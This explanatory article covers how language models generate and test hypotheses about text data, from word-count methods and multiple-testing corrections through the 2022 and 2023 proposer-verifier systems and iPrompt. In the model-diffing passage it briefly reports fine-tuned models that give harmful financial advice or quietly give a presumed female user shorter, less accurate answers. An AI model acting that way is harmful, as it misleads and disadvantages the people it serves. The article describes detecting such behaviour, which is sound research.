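# Data-driven hypothesis generation with language models

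## Hypotheses, observations and how one is checked against the other

Data-driven hypothesis generation is the task of reading a set of observations and describing in plain words which of their features go with a recorded outcome. The observations are usually texts, such as hotel reviews, news headlines or a caseworker's notes. Each text has its own outcome, such as how many clicks the headline drew or whether the agency opened a case. People used to do all of this reading, but since 2022 researchers have been giving it to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to respond to written instructions. The model reads some of the examples and proposes hypotheses such as "headlines that ask a question get fewer clicks". A separate step then checks each hypothesis against examples the model did not read.

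### The task

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether generated hypotheses are correct, gives a formal version. Suppose that the outcome y of an observation x depends on certain features z of the observation, so that y = f(z). Someone has to extract these features from the raw text, so z = g(x). A hypothesis states in words which features matter and how they relate to the outcome. In one of the benchmark's tasks, x is a pair of tweets and y records which of the two drew more retweets. A model proposed that tweets with a particular feature, addressing the audience directly, get more retweets. Ordinary statistics could have estimated the relation between this feature and retweets, but only after somebody had thought of the feature and recorded it for each tweet.

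In their methods lecture for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) describe a hypothesis as a function h(x), which often equals 1 when the text has a named feature and 0 when it does not. They add that no researcher can list every such function in advance. Still, people can recognise a good hypothesis when they see one.

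A predicate is a phrase that is true or false of a single text. It can be true of a text that shares no words with it. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "mentions about family", which is true of the sentence "My daughter loves me".

The terms induction and abduction, both from logic, appear throughout this literature. Induction is generalising a pattern from cases, such as concluding from reviews that passengers on the cheap airline complain about legroom more often. Abduction is proposing an explanation for the cases, such as that the cheap airline fits more seats into each plane. Usage varies, though. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of the field, follows the philosopher Charles Peirce, for whom abduction produces the hypothesis and induction tests it. Under that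 definition, a language model that spots the legroom pattern is doing abduction, and checking the pattern on fresh reviews is induction.

Data-driven hypothesis generation excludes what Liu and colleagues call ideation, in which a model reads published papers and suggests new research projects. Their example is proposing an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models. Much of the work called "AI for science" is ideation. A research idea of this kind must first of all differ from what exists, but an explanation of data need not. An applicant who wonders why a college turned them down wants the true reason, even if it is obvious. A hypothesis is therefore judged first on whether it fits data, above all data that was not used to produce it. Novelty is a separate and more subjective criterion.

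### An informal step in a formal business

The usual argument for automating hypothesis generation starts from an observation by the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, that science is "curiously asymmetric." Researchers test ideas with statistics and formal models, but they get the ideas through a looser process of intuition, inspiration and creativity. Ludwig and Mullainathan see having an idea as already a kind of data analysis, which the researcher does mentally on remembered cases. But nobody else can inspect that analysis or run it again.

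Ludwig and Mullainathan think two developments make a more systematic way of generating hypotheses possible. Algorithms can now find patterns in images and text, including patterns that people miss. And much of what researchers once knew only as impressions is now recorded in files, from bodycam footage to company filings. In their own demonstration, on mug shots and judges' jailing decisions, a trained predictor chooses the examples that people then describe.

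Dell and Rambachan also argue that economists rely too much on survey items and administrative records. These contain only what somebody decided to measure, so research keeps returning to the same few variables. Free text records things that no one thought to ask about.

### Word counts, regressions and topics

Analysts had ways of comparing bodies of text, some of them good, long before language models. *Text as Data* (Gentzkow, Kelly and Taddy, 2019) surveys them for economists. Nearly all begin by turning each document into a list of word counts, called a "bag of words". Once common words and word endings are removed, "Good night, good night! Parting is such sweet sorrow" becomes good 2, night 2, part 1, sweet 1, sorrow 1. This loses the word order, but counting two-word phrases recovers some of it, which helps when a phrase like "death tax" has a political flavour that neither word has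 alone.

Analysts can use word counts in several ways. The most common in social science was a dictionary, where they decide beforehand which words signal optimism or policy uncertainty and count them, so the hypothesis has to come first. Regression gives every word a weight for predicting the outcome. Since there are often more words than documents, analysts add a penalty that forces most of the weights to zero, and they set its strength by testing how well the fitted model predicts the outcome for documents left out of the fitting. Topic models use no outcome and group words that tend to occur in the same documents.

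The simplest way to compare two groups' texts is to find the words one group uses more than the other, but this easily goes wrong. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, tested the standard measures on US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. By raw counts, "the", "of" and "and" came out as Republican words, because raw counts favour whichever side talks more. When they compared each word's share of the party's total instead, "to" still topped the Democratic list and "the" the Republican one. Ratios have the opposite problem and favour rare words. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which seems informative, but for "April" the figure was 7.4.

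The fault in each case is ignoring chance variation. By luck, very common words produce large differences and rare words produce large ratios. Monroe and his co-authors divide each word's score by its standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from having only a sample. They also pull the scores towards "no difference" unless the data strongly support a difference. Dividing by the standard error alone gives much more sensible lists. In these lists, Republican senators talk about the baby and the details of the procedure, while Democratic senators talk about women and their right to choose.

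That last sentence is a hypothesis, unlike the word list. The authors read the list and used their knowledge of the politics to supply the claim about how each party framed the issue. Their statistics tested the words one by one, and nobody checked whether individual speeches argued from the baby's point of view. Less familiar words are harder to turn into a hypothesis. One version of the ratio measure put "bankruptci", the stem of "bankruptcy", among the most Democratic words on abortion. A reader could not tell from the word alone that a Democratic senator had proposed an amendment to stop clinic protesters from escaping fines by declaring bankruptcy.

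Topic models also leave a gap between keywords and concepts. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a typical topic, "feminist, feminism", with the concept an analyst would want, "Criticism of Feminism", together with explicit criteria for which texts belong to it. The keywords fit an attack on feminism and a defence of it equally well. Better statistical fit does not close the gap. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) found that topic models that predict unseen text better may produce topics that make less sense to people.

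Word counts have one advantage over predicates, in that anyone who counts "April" gets the same number. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, point out that a hypothesis in ordinary language has no canonical interpretation. For example, annotators from different social backgrounds disagree about whether a given sentence is offensive. The result of checking a predicate therefore depends on who or what judges it.

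### Checking one hypothesis

Take an invented example. An analyst has reviews of two airlines, A and B, and a hypothesis: reviews of A more often satisfy the predicate "mentions lack of legroom". A judge reads 200 reviews of each and answers yes or no every time. The answer is yes for 60 of the A reviews and 28 of the B reviews. The two rates are 0.30 and 0.14, and the difference between them is the validity of the predicate:

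V = 60/200 − 28/200 = 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16

Validity would be 1 if every A review included a complaint about legroom and no B review did, and 0 if the complaint were equally common in both.

The standard error of the 0.16 difference is √(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.14 × 0.86/200), or about 0.041, so the gap is about four standard errors from zero. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by chance if the predicate were equally common in both groups, and here it is roughly 1 in 20,000. By convention, researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05, or 1 in 20, as worth attention.

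A small effect can have a small p-value. The hypothesis is almost certainly true of these airlines but explains little. Someone guessing the airline from the legroom complaint alone would be right 232 times out of 400, or 58%, compared with 50% by chance.

The counts above are made up, but Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that the same predicate separated real reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary from reviews of the parent airline. Their estimate of its validity was also 0.16, with a p-value of 0.00115 from fewer than 200 reviews.

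Some authors, such as Dell and Rambachan, reverse the comparison and define validity as the average outcome among texts that have the feature minus the average among texts that lack it. In the example, 60 of the 88 reviews that mention legroom are about airline A, as are 140 of the 312 that do not, so the difference is 0.68 − 0.45 = 0.23. This difference always has the same sign as the first version, but its size can differ and depends on the mix of A and B reviews in the sample. The second version also works unchanged when the outcome is a number, such as clicks. Validity figures from different papers are comparable only when the papers use the same definition.

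### Why the data must be fresh

This assumes that the hypothesis did not come from those 400 reviews. Suppose instead that a model reads ten reviews, five for each airline, and that three of the A reviews happen to mention rain. It may well propose "mentions bad weather". That hypothesis looks excellent on the ten reviews because the model drew it from them.

The remedy is to set some data aside before generating hypotheses and to keep these held-out data out of the generating step. Zhong and colleagues split each collection of texts in half, using one half to explore and the other to validate. Dell and Rambachan call this separation a firewall and conclude that, if it holds, it does not matter how the hypotheses came about. The same test applies to a professor's hunch and a language model's guess, and it requires no theory of how either arose.

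Language models make it harder to keep the data used to test a hypothesis separate from the data used to generate it. A model's training text may have included the held-out reviews, or published findings about them, in which case the data are not new to the model even if the analyst withheld them. Splitting the data also leaves fewer examples to generate hypotheses from, which is a real loss when there are only a few hundred case notes.

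### Why many candidates are worse than one

The larger difficulty is that models generate many hypotheses. Suppose a model writes 60, all of them false. If the analyst tests each on held-out data and keeps those with a p-value below 0.05, about three will pass, since 60 × 0.05 = 3. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 95%. Held-out data do not prevent these false positives, which occur by chance even when each test is done correctly.

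Picking the top-ranked candidate tends to overstate its validity. With 200 reviews on each side, the highest-scoring of 60 predicates whose true validity is zero would show a validity of just under 0.1 on average. A genuine predicate that ranks first will usually owe part of its score to luck too. The simple remedy is to measure the top predicate again on new data. There are also statistical corrections for this selection bias.

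The oldest correction for false finds divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. With 60 candidates, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, which excludes nearly all the false finds but also many true ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows some false finds but limits their share. The analyst picks a tolerable share, say 10%, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and gives each its own threshold: 0.10 × 1/60 for the first, 0.10 × 2/60 for the second, and so on. The analyst then finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold and keeps that candidate and all those before it.

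Suppose the sorted p-values begin 0.00005, 0.004, 0.0045 and 0.03, and the first four bars are about 0.0017, 0.0033, 0.005 and 0.0067. The second value is above its bar, but the third is below its own, so the analyst keeps the first three candidates if every later value is above its bar. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests would have kept only the first. When the tests are independent, or related in certain benign ways, on average no more than 10% of the candidates the procedure keeps will be false.

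The 2023 system of Zhong and colleagues produced 3,296 hypotheses that passed an automatic screen. The team picked 21 of them by hand, partly for being likely to reach a small p-value, and paid crowd workers to judge them on held-out texts. Benjamini-Hochberg at a 10% false discovery rate kept 13 of the 21. Dell and Rambachan wrongly present this result as 13 survivors out of 3,296 candidates, in a widely cited illustration of the need for such corrections. The other 3,275 were never tested, so we can't tell from these figures how many would have passed. The team tested so few because the 21 checks cost about $1,500, or some $70 each, and at that price nobody checks thousands by hand. The systems built since 2022 therefore use a language model to judge hypotheses as well as propose them.

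## 2022: describing how two sets of texts differ

Zhong and colleagues built the first system of this kind at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022. It takes two collections of texts and returns short descriptions that are true of one collection more often than the other. For example, given this year's and last year's tweets about the pandemic, it might return "is optimistic about the pandemic". Their 2023 successor keeps most of the design but also takes the user's question as input.

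### The accuracy of a description

The 2022 system compares texts in pairs, whereas validity is based on yes-or-no judgments of single texts. A hypothesis is a function h(x1, x0), where x1 is a text from the collection of interest and x0 is a text from the other one. The function equals 1 if x1 fits the description better than x0 does, and 0 otherwise. Anyone can measure whether a text "is longer in sentence length", but whether it "is more positive" is a matter of opinion, so the team defined the right answer as the majority vote of crowd workers.

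The classification accuracy of a hypothesis is the average of h over random pairs:

CA(h) = E[h(x1, x0)]

CA is how often someone would be right if they saw one random text from each collection and had to match each text to its collection using only the description. A description that separates the collections perfectly scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.5.

For a plain yes-or-no predicate, classification accuracy (CA) and validity (V) carry the same information. If a pair counts as half right when both texts satisfy the predicate or neither does, then CA = ½ + V/2. The legroom complaint has a validity of 0.16, so its classification accuracy is 0.58, as before. Comparing pairs helps with descriptions that come in degrees. For example, most complaints are negative, but a reader can still tell which of two is more negative.

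Finding the best description is now a standard machine learning problem of searching a set of candidates for the most accurate one. But the candidates are all the sentences of a language, and machine learning's usual search method, making small numerical adjustments, doesn't work on sentences. Scoring a single candidate also takes human judgments on many pairs of texts. Zhong and colleagues used language models for both the search and the scoring.

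### Sixty candidates from a few samples

The proposer is GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020 that continues whatever text it receives. The prompt lists five texts from each collection and ends with the unfinished sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". It lists only five from each because GPT-3 could take in at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time.

A typical completion would be "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This makes two claims, one of them about a whole group, but the verifier judges individual texts. The team therefore stopped GPT-3 from writing words like "group" and cut off each completion at the first comma or full stop.

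Five random texts may not show the difference. In the airline example, 70% of the reviews of airline A don't mention legroom, so about one prompt in six would contain no legroom complaint from A. To make the difference more likely to appear, the team trained RoBERTa, a smaller model that is good at classifying texts, to predict which collection each text came from. They then sampled texts for the prompts from three pools: the 5% of texts about which RoBERTa was most confident, the top 20%, and all of them. With ten sets of samples per pool and two completions per set, GPT-3 wrote 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 candidates.

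Texts that a classifier finds easy are not typical, though, and a description that fits them may fit few of the others. The verifier therefore works on random pairs. It is UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It receives two sentences, A and B, and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" The team asked each question twice, swapping the two sentences the second time, and combined the answers:

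ĥ(x1, x0) = ½ [a(x1, x0) − a(x0, x1) + 1]

Here a is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the verifier answers yes in one order and no in the other, the pair scores 1 or 0, depending on which text it picks. If it gives the same answer both times, the pair scores ½, so a general tendency to answer yes doesn't raise the score. The system averages this score over 400 random pairs for each candidate and returns the five candidates with the highest averages.

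As with the airline predicates, luck inflates the top score. The best of 60 candidate descriptions that are no better than chance could score about 0.56 on 400 pairs. The team drew the pairs from the same collections as the prompts and computed no p-values for the descriptions, so the output is a ranked list of hypotheses that still need testing.

In an appendix the team restates the design in terms of probability. Let X be some sample texts and Y the collections they came from. Then

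p(h | X, Y) ∝ p(h) × ∏ p(Yᵢ | Xᵢ, h)

A hypothesis is probable if it was plausible beforehand and helps predict which collection each text came from. The proposer guesses the equation's left-hand side directly from ten texts. The verifier estimates the factors on the right and can use as many texts as the budget allows.

### Training data written backwards

Nobody had trained GPT-3 or UnifiedQA for these tasks, and no suitable training data existed, so the team made some, starting with the target hypotheses. They wrote ten, then repeatedly showed GPT-3 five from the pool and added any new ones it generated, until they had 302. These ranged from "is written in first person" to "supports universal healthcare".

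Next, GPT-3 wrote texts to fit each hypothesis. It tended to repeat the hypothesis, producing "I love school" for "loves school", so the team listed forbidden words by hand. GPT-3 then wrote less obvious examples, such as "My advisor is really helpful and I learned a lot."

The team mostly reused texts written for other hypotheses as examples that did not fit a given hypothesis. But a random text may well satisfy a hypothesis like "uses past tense", so in such cases the team added an opposite, such as "uses future tense", and used its texts. Three crowd workers then checked whether each text fitted its hypothesis, and the majority decided. If fewer than five texts passed, the team wrote more themselves.

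The team used each of the 302 hypotheses to make training examples for both models. Each of the proposer's examples contained five texts that fit the hypothesis and five that did not, with the hypothesis as the correct answer. The verifier's examples were 30 pairs of texts per hypothesis, with known answers. The team then fine-tuned both models by training them further on these examples. The examples are cleaner than real data because every text on one side fits the hypothesis, whereas most real reviews of a cramped airline never mention legroom.

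### Results on 54 tasks

The team tested the system on 54 existing datasets in which each text belongs to one of two classes. The datasets covered subjects such as news topics, grammatical errors and stances on abortion, and people had already described the positive class of each. The team gave the system the texts of both classes and checked whether any of its five descriptions matched a human one.

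An automatic measure of sentence similarity barely distinguished the versions of the system, scoring them all between 0.899 and 0.930. The researchers therefore graded 1,350 descriptions by hand, without knowing which version had written each. The four grades were same in meaning ("is about sports" and "is related to sports"), close ("is about sports" and "is about sports team"), merely correlated ("there is an earthquake" and "people need shelter"), and unrelated. Each version's result on a task was the best grade among its five descriptions.

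| Proposer | Verifier | Same meaning | Same or close | Share of 54 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters, untuned | none | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion, untuned | yes | 11 | 17 | 31% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion, tuned | yes | 22 | 33 | 61% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, tuned | yes | 31 | 41 | 76% |
| Fixed list of the training hypotheses | yes | 5 | 10 | 19% |

The first two rows use the same proposer, so the verifier accounts for the rise from 4 tasks to 17. GPT-3 had already written a good description for at least 13 more tasks, but without a verifier those descriptions were not picked out from the 60. Because this verifier was tuned, even the 31% depends on the special training data.

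The verifier can only choose among the candidates it receives. When the team replaced the proposer with the list of training hypotheses, the verifier found a good match for only 10 tasks. For 21 others, its best choice was a correlated description. The tuned proposer succeeded on 33 tasks with the same number of parameters as the untuned one, which shows that it was not simply repeating its training data. Tuning the proposer added 16 tasks, and the larger model added another 8. Counting same or close descriptions, the p-value for each step up the table was below 0.01.

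The team didn't test a tuned proposer without a verifier, so the table doesn't show how much the verifier adds once the proposer is tuned. They noticed that the tuned proposer still wrote unrelated hypotheses, repeated training examples or focused on one particular text, and that the verifier helped remove these outputs.

The system also had five attempts at each task to reach the 76%. When only the top-ranked description is counted, the best version's answer was the same as the human description, or close to it, on 32 tasks (59%). On the other hand, the grading treats the human descriptions as correct. Two of the best version's six lowest grades were for the two halves of a dataset called SUBJ, where its descriptions were closer to the truth than the human ones.

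### Mislabelled data and shortcuts

Researchers use the SUBJ dataset to test whether a model can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the "objective" class with the phrase "is a plot summary of a film" and the "subjective" class with "is a quote from a film review". The team checked the 2004 paper that introduced SUBJ and found that the dataset consists of 5,000 snippets from the review site Rotten Tomatoes and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries on IMDb. Several recent papers, including one by Zhong and co-authors, had used SUBJ as a general test of subjectivity.

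In the rows of SUBJ shown on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, one sentence labelled "objective" is about a man who watches sloppy tearjerkers on video. Another praises a filmmaker's "rare gift", which is plainly an opinion, but it is also labelled "objective". A model could do well on SUBJ by recognising plot summaries, without being able to identify opinions.

The team next looked for shortcuts, accidental features that let a model guess the label without doing the task. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) had shown in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that, in datasets of this kind, a simple classifier could often guess the label from the second sentence alone. Crowd workers wrote those sentences, and their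 wording gave clues to the label. To contradict a scene in which a woman sells bamboo sticks, for example, one worker wrote that she is not taking money for any.

Zhong and colleagues gave their system only the second sentences from the "follows" and "contradicts" classes. It returned "contains a negative statement" and "has a negative verb". The pattern is strong. In the training data that *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses, only 1,521 of 206,175 pairs have the label "follows" and contain a word like "no", "never" or "nobody". The answer was already known, so this was more a test of the system than a discovery.

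For a collection of spam text messages, the system reported that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". To check whether this mattered, the team trained a classifier on the data, and it reached 99% accuracy on similar messages. They then gave it ten messages about their own research that contained links, and it marked all ten as spam. When they removed the links, it passed all ten. This is better evidence that links mattered than high accuracy alone, because the team changed the feature and saw the prediction change.

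The researchers also had the system label groups of similar sentences formed by a clustering program. For each of ten groups, one author read 20 sentences and wrote his own description, then picked the best of the system's five descriptions. Based on crowd workers' judgments, the system's descriptions had an average classification accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for his. The comparison is small and somewhat favours the system, which had five attempts per group and a person to choose among them.

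### Weak points

Each hypothesis comes from ten texts. The verifier can reject a bad hypothesis using hundreds of other texts, but it can't add a pattern that the proposer missed in all 30 or so sets of samples. A feature found in 2% of the texts would seldom appear twice in a prompt. Zhong and colleagues suggested using a proposer that could read more texts at once and combining its outputs from different sets of samples.

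The verifier was also weak. When the team used it to score the human descriptions, the average classification accuracy was well below 1. Some of that shortfall must come from the descriptions, as SUBJ shows, and some from classes that overlap. But the verifier also had trouble judging simple facts, such as whether a message contains a link, which a few lines of code could check. In the spam case, the proposer, which was 16 times larger than the verifier, contributed most to the result.

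The researchers graded their own system's output. They did so blind, which protects the comparison between versions, but all the percentages depend on where they drew the line between "close" and "correlated". They acknowledged that grading 54 pairs of collections by hand was slow and kept the test small, and they hoped for better automatic measures.

Jacob Steinhardt, the senior author, also described the work on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *early 2022 paper round up*. A commenter pointed out that "summarizing differences" overstates what the system does. It returns a hypothesis that helps to tell the two collections apart, but that hypothesis may not cover most of their differences. The commenter asked what share of a trained classifier's performance a plain-language hypothesis could account for. Classification accuracy doesn't answer that, because 0.58 may be close to what a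 trained classifier could reach or far below it.

### iPrompt: the explanation as an instruction

Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *iPrompt*, took a different route to the same end. Their system looks for a sentence that explains how an outcome y depends on an input x, and tests it by using it as an instruction. If "add the inputs" is the right explanation of some data, a language model that reads it should become better at predicting 7 from 2 and 5. Formally, the aim is to find the fluent string s that maximises

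Σᵢ f(render(s, xᵢ, yᵢ))

where "render" puts the instruction and one example into a single text, and f is the log-probability that the model assigns to that text. No one has to judge whether a predicate is true of an example. The outcome can also be anything a model can write, such as a number or a translation, and need not be membership of one of two groups.

To start the search, the model reads some examples and writes candidate instructions. For a dataset of sums, these might be "Combine the numbers", "Return the output", "Sum in order" and "Compute the output". The program scores each one on the data and keeps the best, say "Combine the numbers" and "Sum in order". It then cuts each of these off at a random point, leaving "Combine the" and "Sum", and has the model write new endings, which produces candidates such as "Sum the numbers". The program repeats the scoring, cutting and rewriting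 until the score stops improving.

Singh and colleagues tested this with GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters, on 40 tasks with known answers. They counted an instruction as correct if it contained one of a few keywords. On ten arithmetic tasks, the top-ranked instruction was correct 60% of the time, compared with 3% when they asked the model for an instruction once, without scoring. On two collections of language tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the figures were 37% and 28%, compared with 1% for asking once. An older method that changes one word at a time to improve the score was correct between 7% and 13% of the time, and its instructions were unreadable, such as "Returns Adding togetherFont accomplish" for addition.

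The keyword rule is generous. For example, iPrompt's answer for addition, "Create a function named 'sum'", counts as correct. But iPrompt's advantage doesn't depend on the rule, because four PhD students who rated the explanations for accuracy and readability also preferred iPrompt's by a wide margin.

Here too, selecting candidates mattered more than writing them. Singh and colleagues measured how high the first correct instruction ranked, on a scale where 1 means always first. The result was 0.418 when GPT-J both wrote and scored the candidates. It fell only to 0.399 when a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote them, but to 0.211 when the small model scored them. A model that can't do a task even with the right instruction can't identify that instruction either. With the correct instruction, GPT-J solved 54% of the arithmetic problems but only 9% of those in the harder language collection.

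iPrompt did badly on the 54 tasks of Zhong and colleagues. With Galactica, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on scientific text, its top instruction was correct 4.3% of the time, compared with 5.2% for asking once. The instructions that GPT-J produced for these tasks suggest why. Many concern the words "yes" and "no", which were the labels in the data, and one begins 'string contains "no" or'. The limit of six tokens can't have helped. These percentages aren't comparable with the 76%, which came from a much larger, specially trained model and a different way of grading. But guessing a rule such as "add" and describing how two bodies of text differ are evidently separate skills. From 2023 onwards, inducing exact rules from a few examples became a line of research in its own right.

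### Propose and verify since 2022

Researchers first separated the proposer from the verifier because GPT-3 could read only a little text at once. Models can now read far more, but researchers still use the split. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) applied it to pictures, using a proposer that reads captions of a few images and a ranker that scores every image in both sets. *RadDiff* (2026) applies the same design to X-rays and other scans and shows the proposer 20 images from each set. According to the paper, no existing model can reliably reason over two sets of thousands of images. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) compared a two-stage system with a single-stage one on pictures of road scenes. The two-stage system scored higher on all three test collections, and the largest gap was 0.64 to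 0.49.

For text, researchers now often use the design to compare the behavior of two language models. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) adds the statistics that the 2022 system lacked. A judge scores held-out texts without being shown which model wrote them, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of reported differences that are false.

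*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) also drops the five-sample prompt. Instead, a language model notes the differences between two models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A program groups similar notes, and a language model turns each group into one hypothesis. A judge then checks the hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

Kempf and colleagues also criticise scores that, like classification accuracy, combine how often a hypothesis applies with how reliable it is when it does. One of their hypotheses was that a model trained on risky financial advice "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". It applied to only 3.4% of the answer pairs, but always picked out the right model when it did. If the other pairs count as half right, its classification accuracy is 0.517, the same as for a hypothesis that applies to every pair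 and is right 51.7% of the time, though most people would want to hear about the harmful advice first. They therefore report frequency and accuracy separately.

They also checked the judge against a simple pattern search. Their system proposed that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite uses more tables than the stable version, and the judge found this difference in 11.4% of cases. The pattern search found tables in 13.9% of the preview version's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's, a difference of 13.2 points.

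In another test, the researchers compared an ordinary model with one trained to assume that its user is a woman. The system found that the trained model gave shorter and less accurate answers, but it did not detect the assumption itself, which the model almost never stated in response to those prompts.

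## 2023: directing the search with the user's question

The 2022 system receives two collections of texts but not the user's reason for comparing them. It returns whatever separates them best, which can be useless. Suppose a teacher compares high-scoring and low-scoring essays to learn which writing habits lead to better marks. The description "achieves higher scores" is true of every essay in the first collection and none in the second, so it has the highest possible validity, 1, even though the teacher learns nothing from it.

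Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that the user's question should be part of the input. They called the task D5, after the five Ds in "goal driven discovery of differences between text distributions via language descriptions". A D5 problem consists of two collections of texts and a written goal. For instance, one collection might hold reports by patients who took drug A, the other reports by patients who took drug B, and the goal might be to compare the side effects. A good answer would be that patients on drug A more often mention feelings of paranoia.

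### Scoring validity and relevance separately

To measure validity, the team showed crowd workers a predicate and a text and asked how certain they were that the predicate was true of the text. "Certainly yes" counts as 1, "likely yes" as 0.75, "neutral" as 0.5, "likely no" as 0.25 and "certainly no" as 0. The average over three workers is T(h, x), the certainty that hypothesis h is true of text x. Validity is then the difference between the two collections' averages, measured on held-out texts:

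V(h) = E[T(h, x) for x in A] − E[T(h, x) for x in B]

This is the earlier airline calculation, with degrees of certainty in place of yes and no. Hesitant raters therefore lower the score. If they always answered "likely" instead of "certainly", V would be half as large.

Paying crowd workers to judge every candidate would be too expensive, so the system estimates validity with a language model. The estimate, V′(h), uses the same formula with the model's answers in place of T. To build the model, the team further trained Flan-T5, an open model from Google, on 3,138 pairs of hypotheses and texts that crowd workers had rated. They never used the model on a problem whose pairs were in its training data.

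Relevance has its own scale, from 0 to 2. If the goal is to find how good essays differ in writing style, "write in first person" scores 2 because it describes style. "Use the word 'I'" scores 1 because it only hints at a point about style. "Argue for abortion" and "achieves higher scores" both score 0, although the latter is perfectly valid.

### From a goal to a list of hypotheses

The proposer is text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contains up to 25 texts from each collection, the goal, and a request for a list of hypotheses. As in 2022, a trained classifier picks texts that are typical of their own collection. A new rule prevents any single word from being much more common in one collection's texts than in the other's within a prompt, which discourages trivial answers such as "uses the word 'hey' more often". The system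 keeps building prompts from different texts until it has 60 hypotheses.

Many of these hypotheses describe a whole collection, as in "is more likely to include slang", so GPT-3 rewrites them as descriptions the verifier can check against a single text, such as "includes slang". The verifier then estimates V′ on the half of the data reserved for exploration. A t-test, which measures how easily chance could produce the gap between two averages, gives each hypothesis a p-value, and the system drops any hypothesis with a p-value above 0.001. It then repeats the process to find what is more common in the second collection.

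The cut-off is strict enough that few false candidates should pass by chance. With 60 candidates in each direction for each of 675 problems, about 81,000 candidates are tested, and about 80 would pass if all of them were false. The greater risk is that the verifier makes systematic errors in judging texts, which p-values cannot detect.

The goal appears only in the proposer's prompt, so any gain in relevance has to come from the proposer. The verifier is not given the goal when it checks whether a predicate is true of a text, so it accepts "achieves higher scores" as readily as "write in first person".

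### SynD5: a test with a planted distraction

Zhong and colleagues built two sets of problems, one with known answers and one without. The set with known answers, SynD5, has 300 problems made from texts that language models wrote to specification. In each problem, two collections of texts differ in two ways, only one of which is relevant to the goal. For example, collection A may consist of English texts, mostly about sport, and collection B of French texts, mostly about art. If the goal is to compare topics, the right answer is "is sports-related".

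The distracting difference holds for every text, while the relevant one holds for 60%, 80% or 100% of them. A system that looks only for the strongest difference will therefore usually return the distracting one, "is in English".

The team ran the system with and without the goal, and with and without the verifier. The system returned its highest-scoring hypothesis when it had the verifier and a random one when it didn't. Another language model, Claude 1.3, judged whether the returned hypothesis meant the same as the correct one.

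| Proposer | Goal and verifier | Verifier, no goal | Goal, no verifier | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

The goal and the verifier both help, and for GPT-4 the verifier helps more. Removing the goal cuts GPT-4's accuracy from 27% to 15%, and removing the verifier cuts it to 8%. As in 2022, choosing among candidate hypotheses matters at least as much as generating them.

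The best result still looks low, partly because the grading is strict. An answer about sport in general is marked wrong if the correct one is about teams recruiting players. When similar answers also counted, GPT-4 scored 53% with both the goal and the verifier, 43% without the goal and 24% without the verifier.

GPT-3.5, the weaker and cheaper model behind ChatGPT at the time, did just as well as GPT-4 as a proposer in some tests. It also scored 27% with the goal and verifier. On a version of the test made from real New York Times articles, which differ in topic and location, it scored 61% and GPT-4 scored 55%. Without the goal, their scores fell to 24% and 28%, respectively.

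Each SynD5 collection contains only ten texts, so the benchmark tests whether a system can follow a goal but hardly tests whether it can find a pattern among thousands of texts. No one appears to have published a rerun with newer models, so these figures describe the models of 2023.

### OpenD5: real questions without answers

The other set, OpenD5, contains 675 problems and 4.4 million texts. Two of the researchers spent nine months reading papers and searching public datasets for questions that people might want answered. The problems come from the social sciences (278), the humanities (169), machine learning (131), business (87) and health (10). Some compare lies with honest messages in the board game Diplomacy, and others compare descriptions of start-ups that succeeded with descriptions of those that failed. Nobody knows the right answers, but people can still judge the answers a system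 gives.

To test the effect of including the goal in the prompt, the team drew 100 problems and, for each, took two hypotheses generated with the goal and two generated without it. Three of the researchers rated all 400 for relevance from 0 to 2, without knowing which prompt had produced them. With the goal, 79% scored 2, 9% scored 1 and 12% scored 0. Without it, the figures were 52%, 16% and 32%.

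The paper's introduction reports a 31% improvement, which an appendix describes as the increase in hypotheses rated above 0. The published ratings instead show a rise from 68% to 88%, which is 20 percentage points, or 29% in relative terms.

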